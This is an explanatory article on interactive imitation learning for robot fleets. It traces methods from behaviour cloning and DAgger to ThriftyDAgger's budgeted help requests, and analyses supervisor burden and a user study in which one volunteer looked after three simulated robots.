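# Robots that ask for help when one human supervises many of them

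## How robots learn from a supervisor who sometimes takes over

In interactive imitation learning, a family of methods for training robots, a person first shows the robot how to do a task. The robot then tries the task alone, and the person, called the supervisor, occasionally takes control to correct it. Each continuous stretch of control by the supervisor is called an intervention. An intervention gets the robot out of trouble and records what to do in that situation, and engineers add the recording to the training data.

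A robot that works well most of the time needs a supervisor only occasionally, so one person can look after several. In *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, Hoque (2024) argues that learning robots have come into large-scale use, in driverless cars and in warehouses that pack online orders, only because they can fall back on people. But if two robots need the same person at the same moment, one has to wait.

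### Copying a person, and where it goes wrong

A robot acts by a policy, a rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to its next action. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning. A person operates the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, while a computer records what the sensors registered at each moment and what the person did. Engineers then fit a policy to those pairs, much as they would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. Where the action is a number, such as a steering angle, training looks for the policy π that minimises the average squared gap

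(1/N) Σ ‖π(sₙ) − π*(sₙ)‖²

Here π* stands for the person's own choices, and s₁ to s_N stand for the recorded states. A state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment.

The weakness is that this average includes only states the person visited. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far left. The car is now a little off the line that the person always held, so the camera image looks a little less like the recordings, and the next steering command is likely to be a little worse. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a robot meets in use "distribution shift."

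Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own states can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps. The first error can happen at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and the policy may then keep erring for all the remaining steps, which can be nearly T. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, there would be an average of 0.1 errors per run if no error led to others, while the bound is 10. This is a worst case, but on some problems the number of extra errors does grow with the square of the task's length.

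More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Adding laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned player that ended up pressed against one had no example to follow and often stayed there.

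In action chunking, a policy predicts a short run of actions from a single observation, and the robot executes all or part of it before observing again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that nearly every large training effort now uses chunking and that it reduces the compounding of errors. They also found that a policy trained to predict actions at many different delays gains some of the robustness of several policies working together. In continuous control, cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which chunking, or adding some deliberate exploration to the demonstrations, prevents this. Neither method teaches a robot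 to recover from a kind of mistake that nobody has shown it how to undo.

### DAgger: labels for the robot's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect the expert's actions in the states that the robot itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy control the robot, and record the states it gets into. Optionally the expert's action replaces the robot's at each step with some probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
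3. Have the expert supply, for every one of those states, the action they would have taken.
4. Add these pairs to all the data so far, retrain, and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

The kart now visits the edge of the track during training, and the data include what the expert would do there. After 15 rounds of one lap each, it no longer fell off. The guarantee also improves. The policy's extra cost grows like uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now the error on the states visited during training. When an expert can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T².

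The drawback is step 3, where the expert has to label everything. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) ran DAgger in a car-racing simulator and collected up to 390,000 frames a round, of which they kept at most 30,000 for training. A person would get tired answering that many queries, though a program can handle them.

People also label badly under these conditions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people rely on seeing the effect of their steering to steer well, but when the robot does all the driving, turning a dummy wheel has no effect. If control switches rapidly between the person and the robot, the wheel seems to lag, and people tend to over-correct, as pilots do when an aircraft responds late. In their simulated driving test, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. They suspect these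 labeling problems were the reason, though they did not isolate the cause.

### The supervisor who watches

Kelly and colleagues' alternative, HG-DAgger (HG for human-gated), lets the human decide when to take over. The robot acts until the supervisor judges that it is in an unsafe state. The supervisor then takes full, uninterrupted control, steers the robot back to safety, and manually returns control. Only data from the periods when the supervisor is in control goes into the training data.

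Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The supervisor took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Over the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to prove much. Their simulations are stronger evidence, and in those HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either of the other methods.

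Some robots still learn from takeovers by a watching human. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a large robot model for folding clothes, refines its policy this way, and the gains can be large. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a policy trained only on human demonstrations got on average 6.82% of the way through two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. One round of corrections raised that to 50.68%, and a second raised it to 79.77%. Some of the gain probably came because the corrections were the first data from the robot itself. Keeping whole corrected runs also worked better than keeping only the interventions, which reached 69.77%.

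Human-gating requires the supervisor's constant attention. Kelly and colleagues note that it does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger, and even willing supervisors' attention wanders. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars and found that they sometimes failed to react in time, or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. The robot also learns less from late help. A supervisor who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows the robot how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road.

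Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed only in how promptly the expert had stepped in. The learner was a simulated humanoid, and a trained policy stood in for the expert because people could not control the humanoid. Average reward was 4,165 with prompt interventions, 3,714 with moderately prompt ones and 3,343 with late ones. So a supervisor dividing their attention among ten robots would miss a few accidents and also produce worse training data. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) write that human-gated methods are hard to extend to fleets because of the burden of continuous monitoring.

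### The robot that asks

In robot-gated learning, the robot decides at every step whether to ask for an intervention, using a test called a request rule. The supervisor can do something else until a request comes. How well this works depends on whether the rule picks the right moments, and the early methods differ mainly in what their rules measure.

SafeDAgger, the method of Zhang and Cho, predicts disagreement. Alongside the driving policy they trained a small classifier to estimate, from the camera image alone, whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount:

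‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ

With τ set at 0.0025, any gap above 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1 counts as unsafe, as roughly a fifth of the first training examples did. The classifier needs the expert's actions during training but not when it runs. Control passes to the expert when the classifier estimates the chance of an unsafe gap at one half or more, and passes back when the estimate drops below that. Only the unsafe states go into the new training data.

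With this switch in place, even the policy trained by plain cloning drove the test tracks without a failure, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. However, the expert was a rule-based program with full access to the simulator, which can take control instantly and hand it back a moment later without being disrupted. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho had the classifier predict a second ahead and saw a similar trend, but a second is still very little warning for someone busy with another robot.

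A fixed tolerance has another flaw, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, set out to mend: it is too strict in open space and too lax beside a wall. They trained several copies of the policy (ten, in one of their tests) and measured how far the copies' actions scatter. Where training data is plentiful the copies tend to agree, and where it is thin they diverge, so the variance serves as a measure of novelty, that is, of how far a state lies from those in the training data. Experts rarely go near danger, the argument runs, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be a dangerous one. The robot may act only if it passes two tests:

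‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ  and  σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the average action of the copies, σ² their variance and a* the expert's action. If either test fails, the expert acts.

This rule is hard to use for requesting help from a person who is elsewhere. Its first test compares the robot's action with the expert's real one, so the expert has to supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains in its restatement of the method. Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to keep queries down. The robot can run only the variance test on its own, and later methods adopted that test.

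*LazyDAgger* changes the test for when the supervisor hands control back to the robot. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) observed that with SafeDAgger's single threshold, the classifier calls for help, changes its output a step or two later, and soon calls again. Each of these changes of control is a context switch, which takes the supervisor time. LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's test for asking, so the robot calls for help when the classifier predicts, with probability at least one half, that the gap between the robot's action and the supervisor's exceeds a threshold β_H. While the supervisor is in control, the computer can measure the actual gap because it has both the supervisor's action and the one the policy would have taken. The robot resumes only when this measured gap falls below a stricter threshold, β_R < β_H, much as a thermostat uses one temperature to switch the heating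 on and another to switch it off. LazyDAgger also adds a little random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, so that the recordings cover more of the surrounding states.

On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger. The more telling test used a real two-armed robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, with a human supervisor and no further learning. The cloned policy succeeded in none of ten trials alone, two of ten with SafeDAgger's rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. LazyDAgger's rule used fewer context switches than SafeDAgger's (21 against 53) but more supervisor actions (43 against 34). SafeDAgger's short interventions had kept ending before the cloth was past the hard part.

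In both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight, the cause was that the robot acted very differently from how the supervisor would have, without asking for help. A watching supervisor might have caught these errors, but in a robot-gated system there may be no one watching.

### What an intervention costs the supervisor

The cloth trials traded more human actions for fewer switches, and whether that is a good trade depends on the price of a switch. A formula from the same group makes this exact. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, the paper behind a later algorithm that asks for help within a budget, define the burden on the supervisor as

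B = C(L + I)

C is the expected number of context switches from robot to supervisor in one run of the task. L is the total time it takes to switch to the supervisor and back to the robot, and I is the number of actions the supervisor takes per intervention. Both L and I are measured in timesteps, where one timestep is the time of one action.

If a robot's request rule produces ten interventions of two actions each, the burden is 10(L + 2), or 10L + 20, where L is the number of timesteps a switch takes. A second rule that produces two interventions of twenty actions each has a burden of 2(L + 20), or 2L + 40. The second rule requires twice as many human actions, but its burden is lower when a switch takes more than 2.5 timesteps. With one timestep per switch, the first rule's burden is 30 and the second's is 42. With ten, the burdens are 120 and 60.

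Hoque and colleagues calculated the same break-even point for LazyDAgger against SafeDAgger, counting the switch to the supervisor and the switch back separately. In the cloth trials, where one action was a whole pick-and-pull of the cloth, LazyDAgger needed 9 more actions and 32 fewer switches, so it was the better choice whenever one switch took longer than 0.28 of an action. For the simulated bodies, the break-even points were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 timesteps. Below these values, SafeDAgger's brief interventions were better.

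In practice, switches usually demand more of the supervisor, who has to drop other work, get control of the robot and understand what has gone wrong. If this takes thirty seconds and the robot acts ten times a second, L is 300. The number of requests then matters far more than the length of the interventions, unless interventions last around a minute or more.

B includes only the supervisor's time, not the robot's. LazyDAgger's formal set-up assumes that a robot can pause its task while it waits for control to change hands. Pausing is harmless when the task involves a cloth on a table, but less so for a car in a junction. The pauses can also become long when one person supervises several robots.

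### When several robots ask at once

Requests waiting for a supervisor form a queue. The simplest way to handle it is first come, first served, where the supervisor next helps the robot that has waited longest. The length of the queue depends largely on utilisation, the share of the supervisor's time spent helping robots. If eight robots each need three minutes of help an hour, including switching time, the supervisor is busy for 24 minutes out of 60, and utilisation is 40%.

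Even at 40% utilisation, robots will sometimes wait for the supervisor, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and two may come together. As utilisation approaches 100%, the supervisor has less spare time to clear one group of requests before the next arrives. Above 100%, work arrives faster than one person can do it, and the queue grows for as long as that lasts.

Engineers have long used queueing theory to share operators among robots, but Hoque notes that the great majority of that work takes the robots' policies as fixed. When robots learn from interventions, each one supplies training data only from the difficulty of the robot being helped, so the choice of which robot to help now affects which requests come in later. Designers of such a fleet therefore have to decide which robot gets the supervisor's attention, whether the others stand still or carry on with a policy that has just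 failed its own test, and who bears the consequences.

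## ThriftyDAgger: asking for help within a budget

Limiting the number of requests is one way to keep a supervisor's queue short, but SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger offer no direct way to do this. Both decide when to request help by comparing a predicted action gap with a threshold that someone has to find by trial and error. A threshold that produces a handful of requests on one task may produce hundreds on another. Brown, who helped design LazyDAgger, lists this among its limitations in his lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning and Interactive Imitation Learning*.

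ThriftyDAgger, which the same Berkeley group published later in 2021, starts from an intervention budget instead. The supervisor chooses α, the share of timesteps at which they are willing to be asked for help, and the robot sets its own thresholds from α.

The algorithm also stops using the predicted action gap as a reason to ask. Hoque and colleagues object, much as EnsembleDAgger did, that a gap that is harmless in open space can mean a miss just before a grasp. Novelty alone is not enough either, because a robot may have approached a crowded shelf hundreds of times and still knock something over. They use the term "bottlenecks" for states that the robot knows well but that leave little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore measures novelty and risk separately, and either one can trigger a request.

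### Measuring novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty as EnsembleDAgger does, by the variance in the actions that several copies of the policy propose. It uses five copies, each trained on a different random resample of the supervisor's data. An action is a short list of numbers (how far to move in each direction, how far to turn, whether to close the gripper), so the robot computes the variance of each number across the five copies and averages the variances.

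Risk needs a second network. Let g(s) be 1 if the task is complete in state s and 0 otherwise, and let π be the robot's policy. The network estimates

Q(s, a) = E[ g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + … ]

where the robot starts in s₀ = s, takes action a and then follows π. E stands for the average over whatever may happen next, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. An attempt ends once the task is complete, so at most one term of the sum differs from zero. If the robot finishes after k steps, that term is γᵏ, and if it never finishes, the sum is 0. Q is therefore the chance that the robot will succeed, marked down a little when success takes a long time. Risk is the remainder:

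Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999. If a robot would finish in 50 steps four times out of five and fail otherwise, Q is 0.8 × 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.796, and the risk is about 0.204. Their longest simulated attempts lasted 175 steps, over which discounting reduces the value of success by less than 2%.

Nobody can observe Q directly, so the network learns it from pairs of successive states. For each recorded step, in which action aₜ led from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, training reduces the loss

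½ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − yₜ ]²  with  yₜ = g(sₜ) + (1 − g(sₜ)) γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

The target yₜ is 1 when the task is complete, and otherwise γ times the network's current estimate for the next state. Over many updates, the value 1 spreads backwards from completed states to the states that lead to them, while estimates for dead ends fall towards 0. The target uses the action the robot would choose in the next state, so the network learns the robot's chances of completing the task even from recordings of the supervisor.

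Completed states are rare in the recordings, so Hoque and colleagues filled a tenth of each training batch with steps that contain one. In the simulated tasks, they also collected new examples of the robot acting without help by having the current policy make ten attempts every 2,000 steps.

The resulting estimate can be fairly rough. Hoque and colleagues point out on their project page that it only has to separate clearly risky states from the rest, which takes much less data than using such a network to choose actions. Still, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, notes that ThriftyDAgger can be only as effective as its novelty and risk estimates are accurate.

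### Asking, and handing back

While the robot is in control, it asks for an intervention if

Novelty(s) > δ_ask  or  Risk(s, π(s)) > β_ask

ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask for help in any novel state, even if the estimated risk is low, because the risk network's training data covers such states no better than the policy's does. Early in training on a task with a ring and a peg, for example, the robot missed its grasp and ended up in a state unlike anything in the demonstrations, so novelty triggered the request. In another attempt, the ring started in an awkward position that the weak early policy handled badly, and risk triggered the request. A ring wedged against the side of the peg also counts as risky.

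The supervisor then keeps control until both of these hold:

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² < δ_back  and  Risk(s, π(s)) < β_back

The first test comes from LazyDAgger. A small gap suggests that the robot is back in a familiar situation, where its risk estimate is somewhat reliable. The second test requires that estimate to be low. β_back is stricter than β_ask for the same reason that LazyDAgger's threshold for handing back control is stricter than its threshold for asking for help.

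### From a budget to four thresholds

ThriftyDAgger therefore has four thresholds, where LazyDAgger had two. The budget sets only the two for asking for help. Each of those is the (1 − α) quantile of past values, meaning that a share α of past values exceed it. For handing control back to the robot, the risk threshold is the median risk over the states the robot has visited, and the action-gap threshold is the average gap, after training, over the states the supervisor has visited. The algorithm updates all four thresholds after every attempt at the task.

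Suppose the robot has visited 2,000 states and α is 0.01. The computer sorts the 2,000 novelty values from lowest to highest and takes the 1,980th, say 0.030, as the threshold, which leaves 20 values above it. It does the same with the risk values and gets, say, 0.85. The median risk is 0.40. If the robot now reaches a state with novelty 0.012 and risk 0.91, it asks for help because the risk is above 0.85. The supervisor frees the ring and the risk falls to 0.60. Although 0.60 is below the threshold for asking, the supervisor keeps control until the risk is under 0.40 and the robot's intended action is close enough to their own.

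Only the ranking of the risk values matters here. If the network's estimates were double the true risks, or their squares, the same 20 states would rank highest. This helps because a learned Q is rarely a reliable probability. But it also means that the robot asks for help in its riskiest 1% of states, however high or low the risk in them is. A policy that nearly always fails won't ask in many states where it has little chance of success, and an excellent policy will still ask in its riskiest states even when the risk is small.

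The example also shows that α limits each test separately. The robot would ask in 1% of its states if the 20 most novel states are also the 20 riskiest, and in 2% if the two groups do not overlap. There may be fewer requests than these percentages suggest, because a stuck robot may pass through a long run of risky states, and a single request deals with all of them.

### Threading a ring over a peg

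Hoque and colleagues' main single-robot test was a simulated peg insertion task, in which an arm picks up a ring from a random position and threads it over a fixed peg. A person steered the arm with a keyboard, first to record 30 complete demonstrations (2,687 actions) and then during each intervention in 10,000 further training steps. ThriftyDAgger ran with α set to 0.01. After training, each method's policy attempted the task 100 times without help. The counts of interventions and human actions below cover only the 10,000 steps, not the demonstrations.

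| Method | Unaided successes in 100 | Interventions | Human actions | Actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 84 | 4,153 | 49 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 124 | 1,705 | 14 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 60 | 2,555 | 43 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 87 | 936 | 11 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 82 | 996 | 12 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 334 | 1,540 | 5 |

Behaviour cloning, with 45 demonstrations instead of 30, also completed 24 attempts. When Hoque and colleagues let the trained robots ask for help during a further 20 attempts, ThriftyDAgger completed all 20, SafeDAgger 17 and LazyDAgger 11. HG-DAgger also completed all 20, with the supervisor watching.

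The comparison with HG-DAgger is surprising because that method had an expert watch throughout and choose every moment to step in. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as wide as 73 against 57 would occur by chance in about one such test in fifty. This estimate covers only chance variation in the 100 attempts. The totals come from a single training run of each method, and a second run might have come out differently. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were at least as informative as the moments an expert picks.

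Part of ThriftyDAgger's gain may simply come from having 56% more data than HG-DAgger. The supervisor acted on 4,153 of the 10,000 steps (about 42%) with ThriftyDAgger and on about 17% with HG-DAgger. Counting the demonstrations, the ThriftyDAgger policy learned from 6,840 human actions and the HG-DAgger policy from 4,392. The behaviour cloning baseline was supposed to offset such differences, but its 4,004 actions match the average of the interactive methods and fall well short of ThriftyDAgger's total.

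The version without novelty collected more human actions than HG-DAgger and still did worse, 49 against 57. The amount of data therefore cannot fully explain performance, and where the supervisor acts evidently matters too.

The result for the version without the risk measure is harder to interpret. Hoque and colleagues take its 49 successes as evidence that the measure is critical, and in some sense it must be. But removing it hardly changed the number of interventions, which went from 84 to 87, while their average length fell from 49 actions to 11. In this run, then, the risk measure mainly affected when control returned to the robot, by keeping the supervisor in control for longer. That could help because the supervisor demonstrates the whole of a difficult passage, or just because it yields over four times as much new human data. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It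 would have helped to keep training the version without risk until it had as many human actions as the full version, 4,153.

### Blocks, cables and a later re-test

ThriftyDAgger's lead over a watching expert looks less secure on the other tasks. In block stacking, also simulated, the arm must place one cube on another, with both starting in random positions. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded unaided in 52 of 100 attempts, and HG-DAgger's in 56. ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions during training, 4,196 against 2,858, so the extra data gave it no advantage here. It beat the other robot-gated methods, LazyDAgger with 40 successes and SafeDAgger with 3. The version of ThriftyDAgger without risk succeeded 31 times, and the version without novelty 8 times.

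SafeDAgger's result shows that counting human actions alone can be misleading. SafeDAgger collected 2,710 human actions on this task, more than twice LazyDAgger's 1,263, but they came in 574 fragments of about five actions each, and it learned almost nothing from them.

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 unaided attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the cloned policy in none. This is the fairest comparison with HG-DAgger because the two methods used nearly equal amounts of human data, 1,728 actions in total against 1,682. But a difference of two successes in fifteen attempts is far too small to show which method is better. ThriftyDAgger clearly beat HG-DAgger in only one comparison, where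 it used much more human data. Still, roughly matching HG-DAgger is quite good for a method that does not need anyone to watch the robot.

Li and colleagues re-tested ThriftyDAgger on a real arm with a large pretrained policy, giving every method the same amount of expert data in each round. They ran 20 attempts per task at each stage. Over two rounds, average success rose from about 49% to 52.5%, compared with about 64% after two rounds of their own method. Success with ThriftyDAgger went from 65% to 70% to 55% on stacking a block, from 20% to 25% to 25% on putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 35% to 50% on moving a slice of bread, and from 75% to 70% to 80% on emptying a basket. They also found that ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during attempts that were going well.

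This result is less damaging than it looks because the experiment left out half the algorithm. Once a request came, the expert kept control until the end of the attempt, so ThriftyDAgger's test for handing back control never ran. If the original gains came largely from how long the supervisor stayed in control, Li and colleagues' design removed that advantage. Their result does suggest that ThriftyDAgger's choice of when to ask, taken alone, is not especially good.

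### What the budget limits

The supervisor acts on 42% of the steps, although a budget of 1% would seem to mean few interruptions. The budget falls short in two ways, and the smaller one concerns the number of requests.

In peg insertion, Hoque and colleagues report novelty switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk switches at 0.79%, and describe each as approximately within the budget. The two rates sum to 1.94%, nearly double the budget. The total rate was lower, at 1.44%, because the robot made 84 requests over the 5,847 steps it controlled. (Brown's slides define α as interventions per robot action, so this rate excludes steps under human control.) These figures are consistent if about a third of the requests met both the novelty and risk tests.

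The same calculation gives 2.3% for cable routing and 2.6% for block stacking, also with α at 0.01. Two thresholds of 1% each cannot explain rates above 2%, so something else must also be raising them. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, explain why a quantile rule of their own can miss its target rate. A quantile of past scores predicts the share of future scores above it only if past and future states are like random draws from one pool. Successive states in a run resemble each other, and the policy keeps changing as it learns, so the rule cannot guarantee its target rate.

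The ThriftyDAgger paper also reports tests on three simulated control tasks, with a trained program as the expert, and counts every step for which the expert supplied an action. With target rates of 10%, 25% and 40%, the totals were 9.8%, 27.6% and 64.5% of what DAgger would have used. The first two are close to their targets, but the third, on a task where an arm pushes a cylinder to a goal position, is far over. ThriftyDAgger also did not learn that task reliably. With the largest set of initial demonstrations, only one run in five reached the expert's level.

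The larger gap between the budget and the supervisor's day comes from the length of interventions, on which α places no limit at all. If the robot makes r requests per step of its own and each leads to I human actions, the supervisor acts on a share

rI / (1 + rI)

of all steps. In peg insertion r was 0.0144 and I was 49, which gives the 42%. Had the robot kept to exactly 1%, the share would still have been about 33%. To bring it down to 10% at that request rate, interventions would have to average 11 actions, which is roughly their length in the version without risk. There is a lever for this. Hoque and colleagues note that β_back can sit at some other quantile than the median, and a looser value would return control sooner. But the supervisor would have to find the right setting by experiment, which is the chore that the budget was meant to remove.

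Even Brown's slides define α inconsistently. One defines it as the desired number of interventions per robot action, and another as the percentage of time the human wants to spend intervening. In this run, the first quantity was 1.44% and the second was 42%. Someone who sets α with the second meaning in mind will spend far more time intervening than they intended.

A robot should ask for help less often as it improves. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its threshold after every attempt. Firouzkouhi and colleagues considered recalculating theirs during training but decided against it, because each recalculation measures the robot against the states it currently visits, which keeps the rate of requests roughly constant. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes a similar objection to any intervention rate that a person fixes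 by hand.

Hoque and colleagues' results after training partly support this. Without help, the peg-insertion policy succeeded in about three of every four attempts, so it might be expected to fail five times in 20. When it could ask for help, it made 27 requests in 20 attempts. Some attempts surely needed more than one rescue, but many of the requests must have come in attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

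### When fewer switches are worth longer interventions

Long interventions may still be a good bargain if being interrupted is what really costs the supervisor. The burden formula B = C(L + I) can settle how expensive an interruption has to be. Over the whole peg-insertion run, with L as the time for a switch to the supervisor and back, the burdens in timesteps are:

- ThriftyDAgger: 84L + 4,153
- HG-DAgger: 124L + 1,705
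- SafeDAgger: 334L + 1,540
- LazyDAgger: 82L + 996

ThriftyDAgger used 40 fewer switches than HG-DAgger but 2,448 more human actions, so it burdens the human less only if L is more than about 61 steps. The break-even point against SafeDAgger is about 10 steps. ThriftyDAgger burdens the human more than LazyDAgger at any L, because LazyDAgger used slightly fewer switches and far fewer actions.

When Hoque and colleagues later had volunteers supervise three robots on this task, each action took the volunteers roughly two seconds, so 61 steps is about two minutes. A supervisor at the controls can switch much faster than that, but one busy elsewhere might not. The break-even points against HG-DAgger are lower on the other tasks, at about 28 steps for block stacking and 11 or 12 for cable routing, where a step took one second.

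The formula also underestimates the burden of HG-DAgger, since it counts only the steps on which the supervisor acts, and an HG-DAgger supervisor has to watch all the others as well. If watching a step is as tiring as acting on one, the burden of HG-DAgger is at least 10,000 steps here, and ThriftyDAgger's is lower at any value of L. The burden of watching a step is presumably somewhere between zero and that of acting on one, depending on whether the supervisor has anything else to do.

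LazyDAgger has no such hidden burden, so its advantage in training is real, but it produced a worse robot, which matters once the robot is at work. In the 20 supervised attempts after training, LazyDAgger's robot made 30 requests and used 290 human actions to complete the task 11 times, or about 2.7L + 26 steps per success. ThriftyDAgger's robot made 27 requests and used 426 human actions to complete it 20 times, or about 1.35L + 21. If a switch takes 10 steps (L = 10), each success with ThriftyDAgger takes about 19 fewer of the supervisor's steps, and the extra effort in training is recovered after about 170 successful runs. Twenty attempts are limited evidence for this estimate, but a warehouse robot may repeat a task 170 times in a day, so the extra training seems worthwhile.

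Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that ThriftyDAgger asks for more human actions, but argue that when switching takes much more time than helping, limiting the number of interventions amounts to limiting the burden. The algebra is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. The average peg-insertion intervention lasted 49 actions, so switching would have to take well over 49 steps. The argument suits supervisors who are busy with something else and hard to interrupt, but not control-room operators whose only job is to answer robots.

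They also suggest that α need not stay fixed. An operator could set it lower at night, when fewer people are available, and higher during training than in deployment, since a trained policy usually needs less help. Lowering α after training would partly answer the objection that robots keep asking after they have learned the task, although a person would have to decide when to lower it. Adjusting α would also make the budget depend on staffing, which seems right if the robots share a few supervisors. However, a lower α at night means that robots will carry on alone at higher levels of novelty or risk, even though their situations are no safer.

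The share of steps on which the supervisor acts puts a rough limit on how many robots one person can supervise. That share was 42% during training, which would allow at most two robots, and about 20% after training, which would allow at most five. These limits assume that switching between robots takes no time and that requests never coincide, so real numbers would be lower. The simulated single-robot tests could not measure the effect of waiting for help, because the simulator paused whenever it was the supervisor's turn to act and resumed only when they pressed a key.

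## Three robots and one distracted person: the ThriftyDAgger user study

To see what happens when robots do have to wait, Hoque and colleagues had ten volunteers each look after three simulated robots.

### Cards, a chime and a queue

All three robots worked on the ring-and-peg task at the same time. The volunteers were aged 18 to 37, and some knew nothing about robotics or AI. After a short practice, each volunteer worked with ThriftyDAgger, LazyDAgger, SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger in random order, for 350 timesteps per method. In every timestep, each robot running on its own took one action, and a volunteer helping a robot took one action with it.

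In the three robot-gated conditions, volunteers played Concentration between requests, a game in which players turn over face-down cards to find matching pairs. The game stood in for work that needs steady focus, such as writing a paper. When a robot asked for help, a chime sounded, and the volunteer had to leave the game at once, switch screens and steer the robot until the algorithm took back control. Any other robots that asked for help stood still until the volunteer reached them, in the order they had asked. The volunteer returned to the game only when no robots were waiting.

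With HG-DAgger there was no card game. Volunteers followed all three robots on video and stepped in whenever they thought it would help.

The robots' first policy was trained on the same 30 demonstrations as in the single-robot tests. Hoque and colleagues doubled the distance the arm moved with each action to save time. This made the task easier for a cloned policy, so they added a little random noise. Each condition lasted only 350 timesteps, so the study tests how well each method runs a small fleet but provides little evidence about how well the fleet learns.

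### The results

The table gives averages over the ten volunteers. The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations.

| Method | Successes, all robots | Card pairs | Interventions | Human actions | Robot actions | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 ± 2.0 | 33.0 ± 8.5 | 7.9 ± 2.1 | 179.4 ± 34.9 | 793.2 ± 86.6 | 25.8 ± 19.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 ± 1.7 | 20.9 ± 7.9 | 10.0 ± 2.1 | 219.5 ± 43.3 | 719.2 ± 89.7 | 37.1 ± 20.5 |
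| SafeDAgger | 3.0 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 8.2 | 22.1 ± 4.8 | 234.1 ± 31.8 | 700.7 ± 70.4 | 38.4 ± 14.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 ± 1.9 | no game | 10.6 ± 2.5 | 198.0 ± 32.1 | 834.4 ± 38.1 | not given |

The paper's headline figures come from the first two columns. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger raised the robots' output by 80% and the volunteers' card score by 58%.

Ten people are enough to support those two results. Even if a different group of volunteers had used each method, gaps as large as 9.2 against 5.1 successes, or 33.0 against 20.9 pairs, would very rarely arise by chance. The evidence on idle times is weaker because they varied so much between volunteers. By the same test, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about one time in five, and the one between ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger about one time in nine. Comparing each volunteer's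 own idle times across the methods might give a clearer answer, but that would require their individual figures.

### Why more rings reached the peg

Less waiting explains very little of why ThriftyDAgger's robots got more done. Leaving out idle time, the three robots were active for 973 steps in total with ThriftyDAgger (793 on their own and 179 under human control) and 939 with LazyDAgger, a difference of under 4%. But ThriftyDAgger's robots completed the task once every 106 active steps, compared with once every 184 for LazyDAgger's and once every 312 for SafeDAgger's. If LazyDAgger's robots had never waited and had kept up the same pace, they would have finished 5.7 attempts instead of 5.1.

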